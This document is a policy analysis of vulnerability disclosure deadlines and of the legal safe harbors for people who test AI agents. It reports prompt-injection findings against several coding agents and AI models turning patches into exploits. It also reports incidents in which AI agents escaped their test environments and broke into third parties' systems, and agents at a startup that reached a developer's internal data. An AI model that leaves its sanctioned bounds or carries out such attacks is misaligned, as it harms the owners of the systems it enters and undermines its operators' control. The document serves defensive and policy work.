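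Part of this early rush comes from the method. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the records contain few late rediscoveries. But some of the rush is probably real. Heartbleed had been in the code for years before two teams found it in the same few days, and a new tool or a widely discussed bug can lead many people to examine the same code at once. A new AI model could do this on a larger scale, because thousands of people get it on the same day.

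### What is known about 2026

Anthropic reported in November that rediscovery was rising but gave no rate, so nobody can use its experience in the formula. Most of the other evidence is individual cases.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the best-known case of several people finding the same flaw. In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, told an online shop that customers could complete purchases without paying. The shop replied that ten people had already reported the flaw, all within about six weeks. Anand asked how many others had found it without reporting it.

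Anand chose this case because it was striking, and many people look for missing payment checks, so the flaw may not be typical. If it were, a 30-day deadline would be far too long. Some flaws also drew multiple duplicate reports before AI. Herr and colleagues found one with 11 duplicates in records that end in 2017. Ten duplicates for one flaw in 2026 therefore don't show how much the average has changed.

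Two Linux flaws from that spring are more worrying, because attackers used both. A security team found the first, Copy Fail, in about an hour of AI-assisted scanning, although it affected versions going back to 2017. The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were using it within days of publication. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and Linux distributors agreed to a five-day embargo on a related flaw, Dirty Frag. Someone else published details within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

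Dirty Frag shows that an embargo can provide little protection, but it is weak evidence about independent discovery because Kim had already submitted patches in public and Copy Fail had just drawn attention to that part of Linux. The other party may have started from the patches or from Copy Fail.

Researchers have better measurements of how long it takes to build an exploit. In Ablon and Bogart's data, experienced developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. They finished nearly a third within a week, and a tenth took over 90 days. In the 2026 experiments by Xiao and colleagues, an AI model built working exploits within hours. The comparison is rough because the model started from patches, while the human developers sometimes put a flaw aside for months and had to make their exploits reliable enough for customers. Still, a finder can no longer assume that an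 attacker who learns of a flaw will need weeks to use it.

Attacks on published flaws have not clearly sped up, at least by the measure Lbath and colleagues used, but attackers were already fast before they had AI models.

None of these sources measures r, because r refers only to hostile finders and most of the people in the duplicate counts reported the flaw to its vendor. Suppose half of flaws are found again within 90 days, but only one rediscovery in ten is hostile. The chance that an attacker has a given flaw is then about 7% by day 90 and 2% by day 30, and the limit on missed deadlines falls from 37% to under 5%. Nobody knows the true proportion of hostile rediscoveries, because attackers do not announce the flaws they find.

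If an AI model found a flaw, the finder can get some idea of the risk that others will find it too by running a widely available model on the same code several times and counting how often the flaw turns up. A flaw that appears in nine runs out of ten deserves a shorter deadline than one that took a week of expert work to find.

### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

A short deadline reduces the risk from attackers only if it leads the vendor to release a patch sooner. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2008 paper by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, uses a mathematical model to explain why it might. In the model, a public body sets the deadline and a vendor decides when to release its patch. The vendor pays the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically takes longer than would be best for society. The public body can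 correct this by shortening the deadline. The model also shows that giving the vendor longer does not always produce a better patch, contrary to a common argument for longer deadlines.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to test how publishing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. Publication made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing a patch each day, publication would cut the average wait from about 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

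This is good evidence that publication gets vendors' attention, but it measures the effect of publication itself rather than the threat of it. Users are exposed during the 40 days that remain. The choice of which flaws to publish also wasn't random, so some may have become public because they were already attracting attention, which would have hurried the vendor anyway.

The evidence on how vendors respond to the threat of publication comes from the disclosure programmes, where vendors tend to finish shortly before their deadline. Project Zero's 2020 trial kept the 90-day deadline but gave vendors a reason to patch early, because finishing sooner gave their users longer to install the update before the details were published. The trial had no significant effect on repair times, so vendors appear to respond mainly to the deadline. All these results come from deadlines of 90 days or more, and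 they may not hold for a 30-day deadline, where testing and release schedules take up much of the time.

Two other economic papers examine the effects of releasing an update. *Network Security* notes that an update protects only the customers who install it, while the accompanying disclosure helps attackers work out the flaw. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between vendors, users and an attacker, and treats releasing an update as disclosure. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the attacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Such an attacker would have found many flaws anyway, while one who finds searching difficult depends on vendors' updates for information. AI models make searching easier, so the argument for disclosure gets stronger as they improve.

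### Periods for different kinds of product

A single deadline for all AI tooling would be too long for some products and too short for others. Nobody has tested the periods below against each other, so they are judgments based on the evidence so far. They apply to serious flaws with no sign that anyone is exploiting them. Once attacks begin, the seven days that Google and Anthropic already use make more sense for every product, and the law may require the vendor to tell the authorities even sooner.

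| Kind of product | Days until an unrepaired flaw becomes public | Days from repair to full details |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 30 | None |
| Installed agent | 45 | 14 |
| Open-source library with many dependents | 90, or 45 if it has paid staff | 30 |
| Protocol | 90 | 30 |
| Model behaviour | 45 | None, except for the exact attack text |
| Hardware or firmware | 120 | 30 |

CERT/CC's 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative's 120 both appear in this table, but each organisation applies its period to nearly everything. If half of flaws are found again within 90 days, 29% are found again within 45 days and 60% within 120. At the slower rate for newly found flaws in Ablon and Bogart's data, the figures are 2% and 6%. If AI has raised the rate of rediscovery as much as Anthropic suggests, 120 days is hard to defend for ordinary software. CERT/CC's 45 days is a better general default, but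 it is short for a flaw in a chip, and a vendor that runs its own service rarely needs that long.

Project Zero's plan to reach 30 days for everyone in 2028 goes further than current evidence supports, though it could prove right if vendors speed up as Project Zero hopes. Anthropic's periods of 30 and 45 days are close to the table's periods for hosted services and installed agents, and its policy already allows more time when a repair is slow to design or deploy.

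### Hosted services and installed agents

The owner of a hosted service can repair every copy at once. OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. Thirty days is plenty of time for a harder repair, and waiting longer achieves little. Google's Jules still had a hidden-text flaw after 81 days, and Devin's maker had not repaired its agent after more than 120 days.

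Customers have nothing to install, so the finder can publish as soon as the fix is live and has passed a retest. An extension makes sense when customers must change something first, as they did with GitHub Actions in 2020. The vendor should then warn them publicly at the start of the extension so they can prepare.

Flaws in hosted software often get no CVE, so publication may be the only way users learn about them. Until the repair is live, the vendor can switch off the affected feature and say it did so for security reasons. After the repair, the vendor should tell users whether an attacker could have read their data and which passwords and keys to replace.

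An installed agent needs more time, because the vendor has to test a release on different systems and users then have to install it. The six repaired agent flaws from the summer of 2025 took 1, 11, 13, 28, 34 and 44 days to fix. A 45-day deadline would have been long enough for all six, but with a 30-day deadline, two would have been published unrepaired unless the vendors had hurried. Even if half of flaws are rediscovered within 90 days, the chance of rediscovery in the 15 days between those deadlines is only 11%. Avoiding that risk doesn't justify publishing a third of flaws before they are repaired. The sample is tiny, though, and a vendor that regularly finishes within 30 days doesn't need 45.

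The 14 days after the repair give users time to install it. Companies that manage their own Windows machines typically need about a week to update 90% of them, and agents that update themselves should be faster. Attackers may work out the flaw from the patch before the 14 days are up, but the AI model in the 2026 experiments still failed on more than half of the patches it tried. Delaying publication matters more for prompt injection, because the report may contain attack text that anyone can paste into a web page.

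On the day of the repair, users should learn that the update fixes a serious security flaw, which versions it affects, and which setting reduces the risk if they can't update yet. An earlier announcement does less good for a product with a single owner, because it tells attackers where to look and most users can't do anything with the product's name alone. An extension of up to two weeks is reasonable if the vendor has a finished repair that failed a test and a firm date for the next attempt.

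### Open-source libraries and protocols

An open-source library is the hardest case, because both risks are high. Anyone can use a model to search the code for flaws, and the people who must fix them may be volunteers. Before AI, open code does not seem to have made flaws easier to find, since flaws in open-source and closed-source software survived for nearly the same length of time in Ablon and Bogart's data. That has probably changed, because the model in the 2026 experiments did better when it had the source code.

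A shorter deadline helps only if somebody can repair the flaw sooner. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 2026 still had no repair in November. When GNOME's maintainers meet a 90-day deadline, they usually do so in the first 30 days. For the remaining flaws, changing the deadline to 30 or 180 days would mostly just change the publication date. Ninety days is a compromise for volunteer projects, but what happens during that time matters more than the length of the deadline.

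If no maintainer has started on a serious flaw after 30 days, the finder should offer a tested patch and, with the maintainer's agreement, ask a company that ships the library to help. Involving another company carries some risk of leaks, which is why Project Zero avoids sharing reports more widely. The finder should therefore bring in only one or two companies that can do the work, not everyone who might want early notice. A project with paid staff doesn't need this step, and 45 days is enough for it. Either kind of project could get up to 30 more days if it has a credible release date.

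Companies that build on the library benefit from early notice that a security fix is coming, because they have to prepare their own releases. The notice should include the library's name and the expected date of the fix, but not where the flaw is. After the fix is released, these companies need the 30 days that follow to ship it to their own customers. Because the patch is public, those 30 days will protect fewer people as models get better at working out the flaw from the patch, so the period should shrink.

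A protocol's flaw may be in a design that anyone can read, so keeping it secret gives less protection from the start. But fixing it can involve every company that has built on the protocol. In the first 45 of the 90 days, the finder and the protocol's owner can work out whether to change the standard or tell developers how to use it safely. The makers of affected products then have 45 days to protect their own users, the same time allowed for an installed agent.

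If the protocol's owner declines to change anything, as Anthropic did when OX Security reported the danger in MCP connectors, the finder no longer has to wait for a new version. The finder should still give products built on the protocol their 45 days, then publish the general problem so that developers who never received a private report can check their own code. A longer delay is justified if the owner has set a date for a new version and developers have begun to adopt it. In the meantime, without describing the attack, the owner can advise users to be careful about whose connectors they install and developers to restrict which programs a connector may start.

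### Model behaviour

Nobody can promise that a model will never follow planted instructions, so a vendor can't show that it has met a deadline for a complete repair. A 45-day deadline works better for preventing the harm described in the report, for example by removing the agent's access to a password file or blocking connections to unknown servers, because a tester can check whether the harm is still possible. If the vendor also needs to retrain the model, these restrictions can protect users in the meantime.

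Waiting for a model to improve can take a very long time. Google accepted the report about Gemini and invisible characters in February 2024 and, by Rehberger's account, still had not addressed it in the model 22 months later. If the finder had published after 45 days, developers would have known by the middle of April 2024 to remove those characters before passing text to Gemini. They could have protected their products without any change to the model, so publication is valuable even when no repair exists.

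The finder should also tell the makers of other models at the start, because the same attack text often works on several models. One extension of 30 days seems fair if the vendor is testing a specific change. The finder can withhold the exact wording of a reliable attack for longer than the description of the problem. This delays attackers only a little, since someone who knows what the model does can easily try many wordings. For some attacks, such as those that use invisible characters, describing the problem also reveals the method.

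In the meantime, the vendor should tell users plainly which permissions are risky. "Do not let the agent read email from strangers while it can also send files" is more useful than a warning that AI can make mistakes.

### Hardware and firmware

A chip maker can't replace the chips it has sold. It may be able to change the firmware, the low-level software built into the device, or ask the makers of operating systems to work around the flaw. Those companies then have to test the change and pass it on to phone makers or cloud providers. This can take months. Project Zero's exceptions for the Exynos modems and for Spectre and Meltdown ran to between 136 and 216 days.

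The Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline is a sensible starting point for hardware. Three teams independently found and reported Meltdown before its publication in January 2018, so even a flaw deep inside a processor may not stay secret. An extension should depend on a written schedule that names each company and the date it will ship its part of the fix. If one company falls behind, the finder can judge whether the other companies' customers should keep waiting for it.

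A chip maker can change a driver like any other program, so a flaw in a driver should get the same 45 days as one in an installed agent. The full details should then wait up to 30 more days, because data centres often have to schedule restarts.

Users of faulty hardware may need a temporary defence most, because they wait longest for a fix. Silvanovich urges all vendors to plan for a serious flaw suddenly becoming public, and to include measures other than a patch, because attackers may find the flaw first. Vendors are already experimenting with temporarily disabling the affected code. A chip maker could prepare a switch for this early in the 120 days and release it at once if the flaw becomes public. Cloud providers could also give their most sensitive customers machines of their own, which protects them from flaws that let one customer's program read another's memory.

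## What the law allows testers to do and what safe harbors cover

In the United States, a company that wants to attack a rival's agent has to consider a law against computer break-ins, a copyright rule against bypassing software locks, and the contract its engineers accepted when they opened an account. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith research from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access. Anthropic's safe harbor covers only lawsuits that Anthropic itself might bring.

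### Unauthorized access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a federal crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The law applies to almost every computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue, for example if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of finding out what an intruder did counts toward that sum, so a few days of engineers' time spent investigating an uninvited tester can be enough.

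For years courts disagreed about whether people who were allowed to use a computer broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had not broken the Act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. The Court asked whether the "gates" to that part of the computer were up or down for him, meaning whether he was allowed to access it, and his reason for doing so didn't matter.

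The ruling helps testers who work for a competitor, because a commercial motive alone doesn't turn permitted access into a crime. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers such as passwords can make access unauthorized, or whether written rules can too. A letter from the vendor withdrawing permission can also put a tester at legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not enough to violate the CFAA, but that a company did violate it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission.

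In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. It def, ines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to make that class of devices or services, or its users, safer. A company that finds a flaw in a rival's coding agent and checks its own agent for the same mistake fits this definition fairly well. A company that also studies how the rival built a popular feature may not, because security is no longer its only purpose.

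The policy binds federal prosecutors but creates no rights for testers, and a later administration can change it. State prosecutors can still charge testers under state computer-crime laws, and the vendor can still sue.

### Bypassing software locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Programs are copyrighted works, so decrypting a protected program to read it can break this rule even if the tester copies nothing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

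The exemption for security research, which the Librarian of Congress renewed in October 2024, covers programs on a device the tester lawfully acquired, even without the software vendor's permission. It also covers other people's systems if the owner or operator agrees. The tester must work in good faith and in an environment designed to avoid harm. The exemption does not allow testers to supply others with tools for bypassing locks, and it gives no protection under other laws.

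In the same round, researchers asked for a separate exemption to test generative AI for problems such as bias and harmful output. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the idea, but the Register recommended against it and the Librarian agreed. The Register reasoned that the obstacles researchers described, such as closed accounts and request limits, came from the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption from the copyright rule would not have removed them.

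This refusal hurt researchers less than it might seem, because it suggests that sending hostile prompts through a product's normal interface usually doesn't count as bypassing a digital lock. But testers still depend on the terms of the vendor's contract, which copyright officials cannot change.

### Terms of service and competing products

AI companies' terms commonly forbid reverse engineering (working out how a program is built by taking it apart or studying its behaviour). They also restrict competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using its services to build a competing product, and OpenAI's forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. A vendor can close the account of a tester who breaks such a term or sue for breach of contract, but the breach is not normally a crime.

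A tester who has not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court thought that the data company hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025. Robison's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, published by Wired that August, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the developer API and compared it with its own models on coding, writing, and handling dangerous requests. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of its terms.

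OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice and that its own interface remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That assurance covers measuring the model but does not obviously extend to attacking Claude Code.

OpenAI was not looking for security flaws, but the ban on competing use has no exception that would protect a company that was. The vendor can also enforce the ban within minutes, without going to court, so each company can stop a competitor's tests just as they become embarrassing. There is no sign that Anthropic had that motive, and it has a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

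### Protection in Europe

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorized access and has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. Until Parliament changes the act, the safe course for testers is to get written permission.

Portugal added a protection for testers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. To qualify, testers must aim only to find flaws they did not create and to improve security by reporting them. They must promptly tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and they must delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the repair. The law rules out phishing, installing malicious software and attacks that overload a service. Testers may not seek any economic gain beyond normal pay for their work. A salaried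 employee should meet that condition, but it is less clear whether the employer does if the report damages a competitor.

Belgium has protected good-faith testers since 2023, in most cases without requiring the system owner's consent. Under the current version of the law, a tester must send a short notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding a flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. The tester may do only what is necessary to confirm the flaw. The tester also needs the centre's agreement to publish, so anyone who publishes on a fixed deadline, as Project Zero does, could lose the protection.

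These laws protect testers only from prosecution in their own countries. A tester in Brussels who attacks a service in California may still face claims there.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A private report from a competitor does not trigger these deadlines unless there is reliable evidence of malicious use, so an ordinary report from a tester will not force a vendor to tell governments about an unrepaired flaw.

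From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. That should make it easier to report flaws to AI vendors that now publish no way to do so, although the act mainly covers products that people install or buy and the remote services those products need. The act gives people who find flaws no immunity from lawsuits.

### What Anthropic promises

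Vendors' own safe harbors fill some of these gaps, but Piao and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the 264 AI vendors they studied offered one. Many vendors had no disclosure policy at all. Among those that did, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe-harbor section, compared with 18% of those that did not. Of the policies that did not mention AI, 36% told testers to comply with the law, but three quarters of those didn't specify which laws.

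Anthropic's current safe harbor is in the bug bounty policy it published on 7 May 2026. The company says it "will not pursue any legal action because of your research" if a tester makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic alone decides whether the effort was in good faith ("in our sole determination").

Anthropic's policy excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions, but not competitors. An OpenAI engineer who follows the rules would therefore seem to qualify, but Anthropic doesn't say in the policy whether its promise not to sue also protects the engineer's employer. The policy also doesn't waive the ban on competing use in Anthropic's commercial terms, so Anthropic could close OpenAI's account without breaking that promise.

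Anthropic's safe harbor binds only Anthropic. A customer whose data a tester sees, or a supplier whose software the tester attacks, can still bring a claim. Anthropic also does not say that it considers the research authorized. This matters because liability under the CFAA depends on authorization, and a clear statement from the system's owner would be strong evidence for the defense in a prosecution.

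GitHub goes further in its own bounty programme.

| Protection | Anthropic | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Company will not sue | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the tester acted in good faith | Yes, including for accidental breaches of the policy |
| Research counts as authorized under the CFAA and DMCA | Not stated | Yes, if it is consistent with the policy |
| Company will not report the tester to law enforcement | Not stated | Yes |
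| Exemption from terms of service | Not stated | Limited |
| Report concerns a third party | Anthropic may share the details as needed | GitHub first seeks the third party's promise not to sue |

Anthropic sets strict rules for testers. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it exists. They may not deliberately look at data on Anthropic's systems, and they must report any accidental access. They also may not attack anyone else's account, trick employees or overload a service. These are sensible limits for a live service. The rules also require testers to obey all applicable laws at all times, which is less helpful because testers want a safe harbor mainly when they aren't sure how the law applies to them.

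Anthropic's bounty covers the company's code and infrastructure. It excludes harmful answers and jailbreaks, which testers report to a separate address. Prompt injection can involve both the code and the model's answers. If planted text makes Claude Code run a command without the user's approval, the fault is at least partly in the program. If the text only makes Claude give a misleading answer, the bounty may not cover the finding, and the tester can't be sure the safe harbor applies.

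The confidentiality rule conflicts most with other companies' disclosure policies. Testers must not tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may, and the policy sets no maximum wait. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 or 45 days for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. A competitor that gave Anthropic the same 30 days and then published without its confirmation would break the bounty rules and could lose the safe harbor. Project Zero could lose it too if it applied its usual deadline to Claude Code. Anthropic could fix this by accepting the same deadlines for flaws in its own products.

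Anthropic's rules on third-party systems have become less clear. The disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) closed on 7 May excluded systems that a third party owned, operated or controlled, even if they used an Anthropic web address. The bounty policy that replaced it refers to "Anthropic's systems" without that exclusion. It also offers a small reward for some flaws that third parties repair, so Anthropic evidently expects reports about them. Anthropic can't give permission on a supplier's behalf, but a tester could reasonably read the change as permission to look at outside software that Anthropic uses.

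The old programme also included the Gold Standard Safe Harbor from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others. Its standard text treats good-faith research as authorized and waives terms of service that conflict with that research. The field for this protection is blank in HackerOne's record of the new policy. That doesn't prove Anthropic withdrew it, but a careful lawyer would ask whether it still applies before testing began.

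### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" on a short public page and refers them to a separate bounty page for the rules. The short page doesn't mention lawsuits. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), when the programme started, testers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized its release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. Anyone who used threats or extortion would lose the safe harbor.

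OpenAI's 90-day target was more useful to a tester than Anthropic's open-ended wait, but OpenAI did not commit to meeting it. OpenAI asked outsiders for roughly the same deference that it now offers other vendors. Under its policy for reporting flaws in their software, it usually waits for the vendor's consent before disclosing them publicly.

OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed testers to look for confidential OpenAI information that had leaked through outside suppliers, such as file-sharing or project-management services, but not to test the security of those services. The rules were more specific about what testers could do than the phrase "Anthropic's systems" is.

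In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty that covers hijacked agents and risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek reported that the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions. One is that anyone testing MCP must obey third parties' terms of service. MCP connectors often belong to other companies, so a small company's ban on security testing could put an attack on OpenAI's own agent outside the bounty's rules.

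Competitors could also be left unprotected when one company's way of reporting flaws doesn't fit another's rules. OpenAI generally does not take part in other companies' bug bounties when it reports flaws, and prefers to write to a vendor's security address. Anthropic moved its reporting into a bounty that requires testers to open accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic, but it also accepts reports through a direct form. If OpenAI's researchers used the form but had not followed the account rules, they might have no safe harbor even though they reported the flaw properly.

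### Proposals for broader protection

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher followed established disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would keep companies from suspending researchers' accounts for doing good-faith research. More than a hundred people signed an open letter in support.

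The second commitment would address what happened to OpenAI in 2025, at least for genuine safety research. Companies suspend accounts partly automatically, and a researcher who probes for dangerous behaviour can look like somebody trying to misuse the model. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted outside bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that suspended researchers should have a transparent appeal. Companies would keep their defences against ordinary misuse but would no longer decide alone who counts as a researcher.

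The proposal was meant for independent academics. A university can vouch for a doctoral student fairly easily, but it is less clear who should vouch for Google's engineers when they test Claude Code. A large company can also afford lawyers and can open another account through a customer or contractor, so it needs protection less and has more ways to abuse it.

In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The text covers research on problems that don't fit the usual definition of a security flaw, which should help with prompt injection. It applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. The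 field for this safe harbor is also blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May policy, which again doesn't show that Anthropic refused it.

### An open-source framework on the tester's own machine

NVIDIA's red team would not need a safe harbor to download a competitor's open-source agent framework and attack it on an isolated computer that the team owns. The CFAA is not a problem because the owner decides who may access the computer. There is also no access control to bypass, because the source code is public and the licence normally lets anyone run and change it.

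The legal risk starts when a test reaches beyond the tester's own machine. If the framework being tested fetches tools from a public registry, for example, the team should run its own copy of the registry, because a malicious test package on the public one could reach strangers. This risk may partly explain why so much of the public record of AI-assisted bug-finding concerns open-source software, which testers can run on their own machines.

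### A closed program on the same machine

Many of the same rules apply if the team installs a rival's closed-source program on a computer it owns. If the team has to decrypt the program to study it, the security research exemption should cover that, provided the team obtained its copy lawfully.

The main legal risk for testers is breach of contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court held a competitor to a licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might otherwise have allowed some of the work. A court might be more lenient with a security team, since the competitor wanted to make a similar product, not report a flaw. But a company that signs such a licence can't assume that good intentions will excuse a breach.

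European law gives users more freedom. Under the EU's software directive, anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and a contract can't take that right away. The directive gives a narrower right to decompile a program, which means turning the finished program back into something like source code. A team could therefore test an agent's behaviour with less contractual risk in Germany than in California, but it wouldn't automatically be entitled to decompile the whole program.

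Under the companies' own disclosure policies, OpenAI could test Claude Code on its own initiative. Anthropic would first have to determine whether it had permission to test a closed-source part of ChatGPT's software, because its policy requires authorization for such testing.

Coding agents rarely run entirely on the user's machine, though, because the model is usually on the vendor's servers. To learn whether planted text can make the agent run a command, a tester has to send that text to the live service. The test is then subject to the vendor's account terms as well as the program's licence.

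### A live service through the tester's own account

With an account that is open to any customer, a tester can, for example, plant instructions in their own document, ask the agent to read it, and check whether the agent sends a dummy password to a server the tester controls. Under *Van Buren*, the tester is using a part of the service that their account is allowed to access. If the vendor's terms allow it, the tester can also open two accounts and check whether one can reach the other's data.

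The legal risk rises sharply once a test reaches data or controls that ordinary customers can't use, because the tester then needs the owner's permission. A bounty policy can give that permission, so its exact wording matters.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed over a test of Anthropic's systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former Department of Government Efficiency staffers had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. They went in through outside software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

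Cathedral said it worked under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and limited its data access to "the absolute minimum". It argued in its draft report that ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced organisations, and called this a warning to American companies. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and industry, so the finding also promotes its business.

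Anthropic confirmed the access but said Cathedral never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to outside tools. Anthropic also said the systems Cathedral reached held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access that day.

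Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications, breaking some of the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done, but did not deny that the problem was real. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and told federal officials about the incident.

Alex Stamos, Cognition's security chief, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though outside applications are a risk for every company. Cognition makes Devin, which competes with Claude Code, so he was not a neutral judge either.

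The bounty policy supports arguments on both sides. It no longer expressly excludes software that third parties run, which helps Cathedral. But it permits only accidental access to data, which is a different standard from "the absolute minimum." If the agents deliberately opened salary records to prove they could, they broke the rule even if they opened only one. The policy also requires testers to look for flaws solely to report them. According to people cited by 凤凰网, Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers, which Anthropic could call a second purpose.

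Outsiders cannot settle the accusation of incomplete disclosure without the logs, and Chowdhary notes that neither side's account has been independently verified. If both sides had kept a complete record of the agents' actions, they would have had much less to argue about. Cathedral has a separate problem with the supplier, which was not a party to Anthropic's promise.

### An automated tester that strays

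An AI agent can leave the system it was told to test without anyone intending it to. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

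The disclosure followed a similar case that month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. In November, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards. Nolan (2026) quotes a critic who asked who is ultimately responsible when an autonomous agent goes outside its boundaries.

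It is unclear how the CFAA applies when an AI agent escapes its test environment and enters a stranger's computer, because the Act's main offences require intentional access. An AI model is not a legal person, so a court would look at what its operators intended. If they honestly believed the agent was in a closed environment, prosecutors would struggle to show that they meant to enter someone else's computer. Intent would be much easier to prove if the operators had noticed where the agent was and let it continue, or had ignored earlier escapes.

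Victims can sue for negligence without relying on the CFAA, arguing that a careful company would have disconnected the agent from the internet before telling it to carry out attacks. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the damage.

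A vendor's safe harbor doesn't protect a tester whose test reaches a third party's system. If OpenAI had let NVIDIA test its agent and NVIDIA's testing program got into a hospital's server, the hospital would not have agreed to anything. The Justice Department's policy might help if NVIDIA had designed the test to avoid harm. A written instruction telling the model to stay within bounds would be poor evidence of that, since models don't follow instructions reliably. A network block that the model could not change would be much better evidence.

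Partners also need to agree on who is responsible for what. Anthropic's misunderstanding was about a basic fact, whether the environment was online. A contract should name the person who checks the connection before each run and the company that pays if the check fails. If an agent gets out of the test environment, its operator should stop it, keep the logs and tell the owner of the affected system at once, because waiting for the next scheduled report would make an accident look like concealment.

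### Terms an adequate safe harbor would need

The existing texts contain most of the necessary parts, but neither Anthropic's policy nor HackerOne's standard texts combine them all. For tests by competitors, a safe harbor should include these terms:

- The vendor declares that research within the rules is authorized under the CFAA and similar laws, and that testers may bypass technical locks for it.
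- The promise covers competitors by name, including both the employee and the employer. In return, the competitor may use what it learns to improve security but not to copy the product.
- The vendor waives any ban on reverse engineering or competing use that would prevent the research. It closes an account only to stop immediate harm, and an outside reviewer hears appeals.
- The outside reviewer also decides disputes about good faith, using written criteria.
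- Testers may publish after a stated number of days without losing protection.
- The vendor lists the outside software that testers may examine and gets its suppliers' written consent. It does not pass a report to any other company without first seeking a promise not to sue.
- Accidental access to data doesn't end the protection if the tester stops, reports it promptly and keeps no copy.
- Automated testers run behind network limits that the model cannot change, and keep complete logs. A named person can stop them at any time.
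- Changes to the policy don't apply to tests that have already begun. Anthropic now protects flaws reported before a change, which leaves out work in progress.

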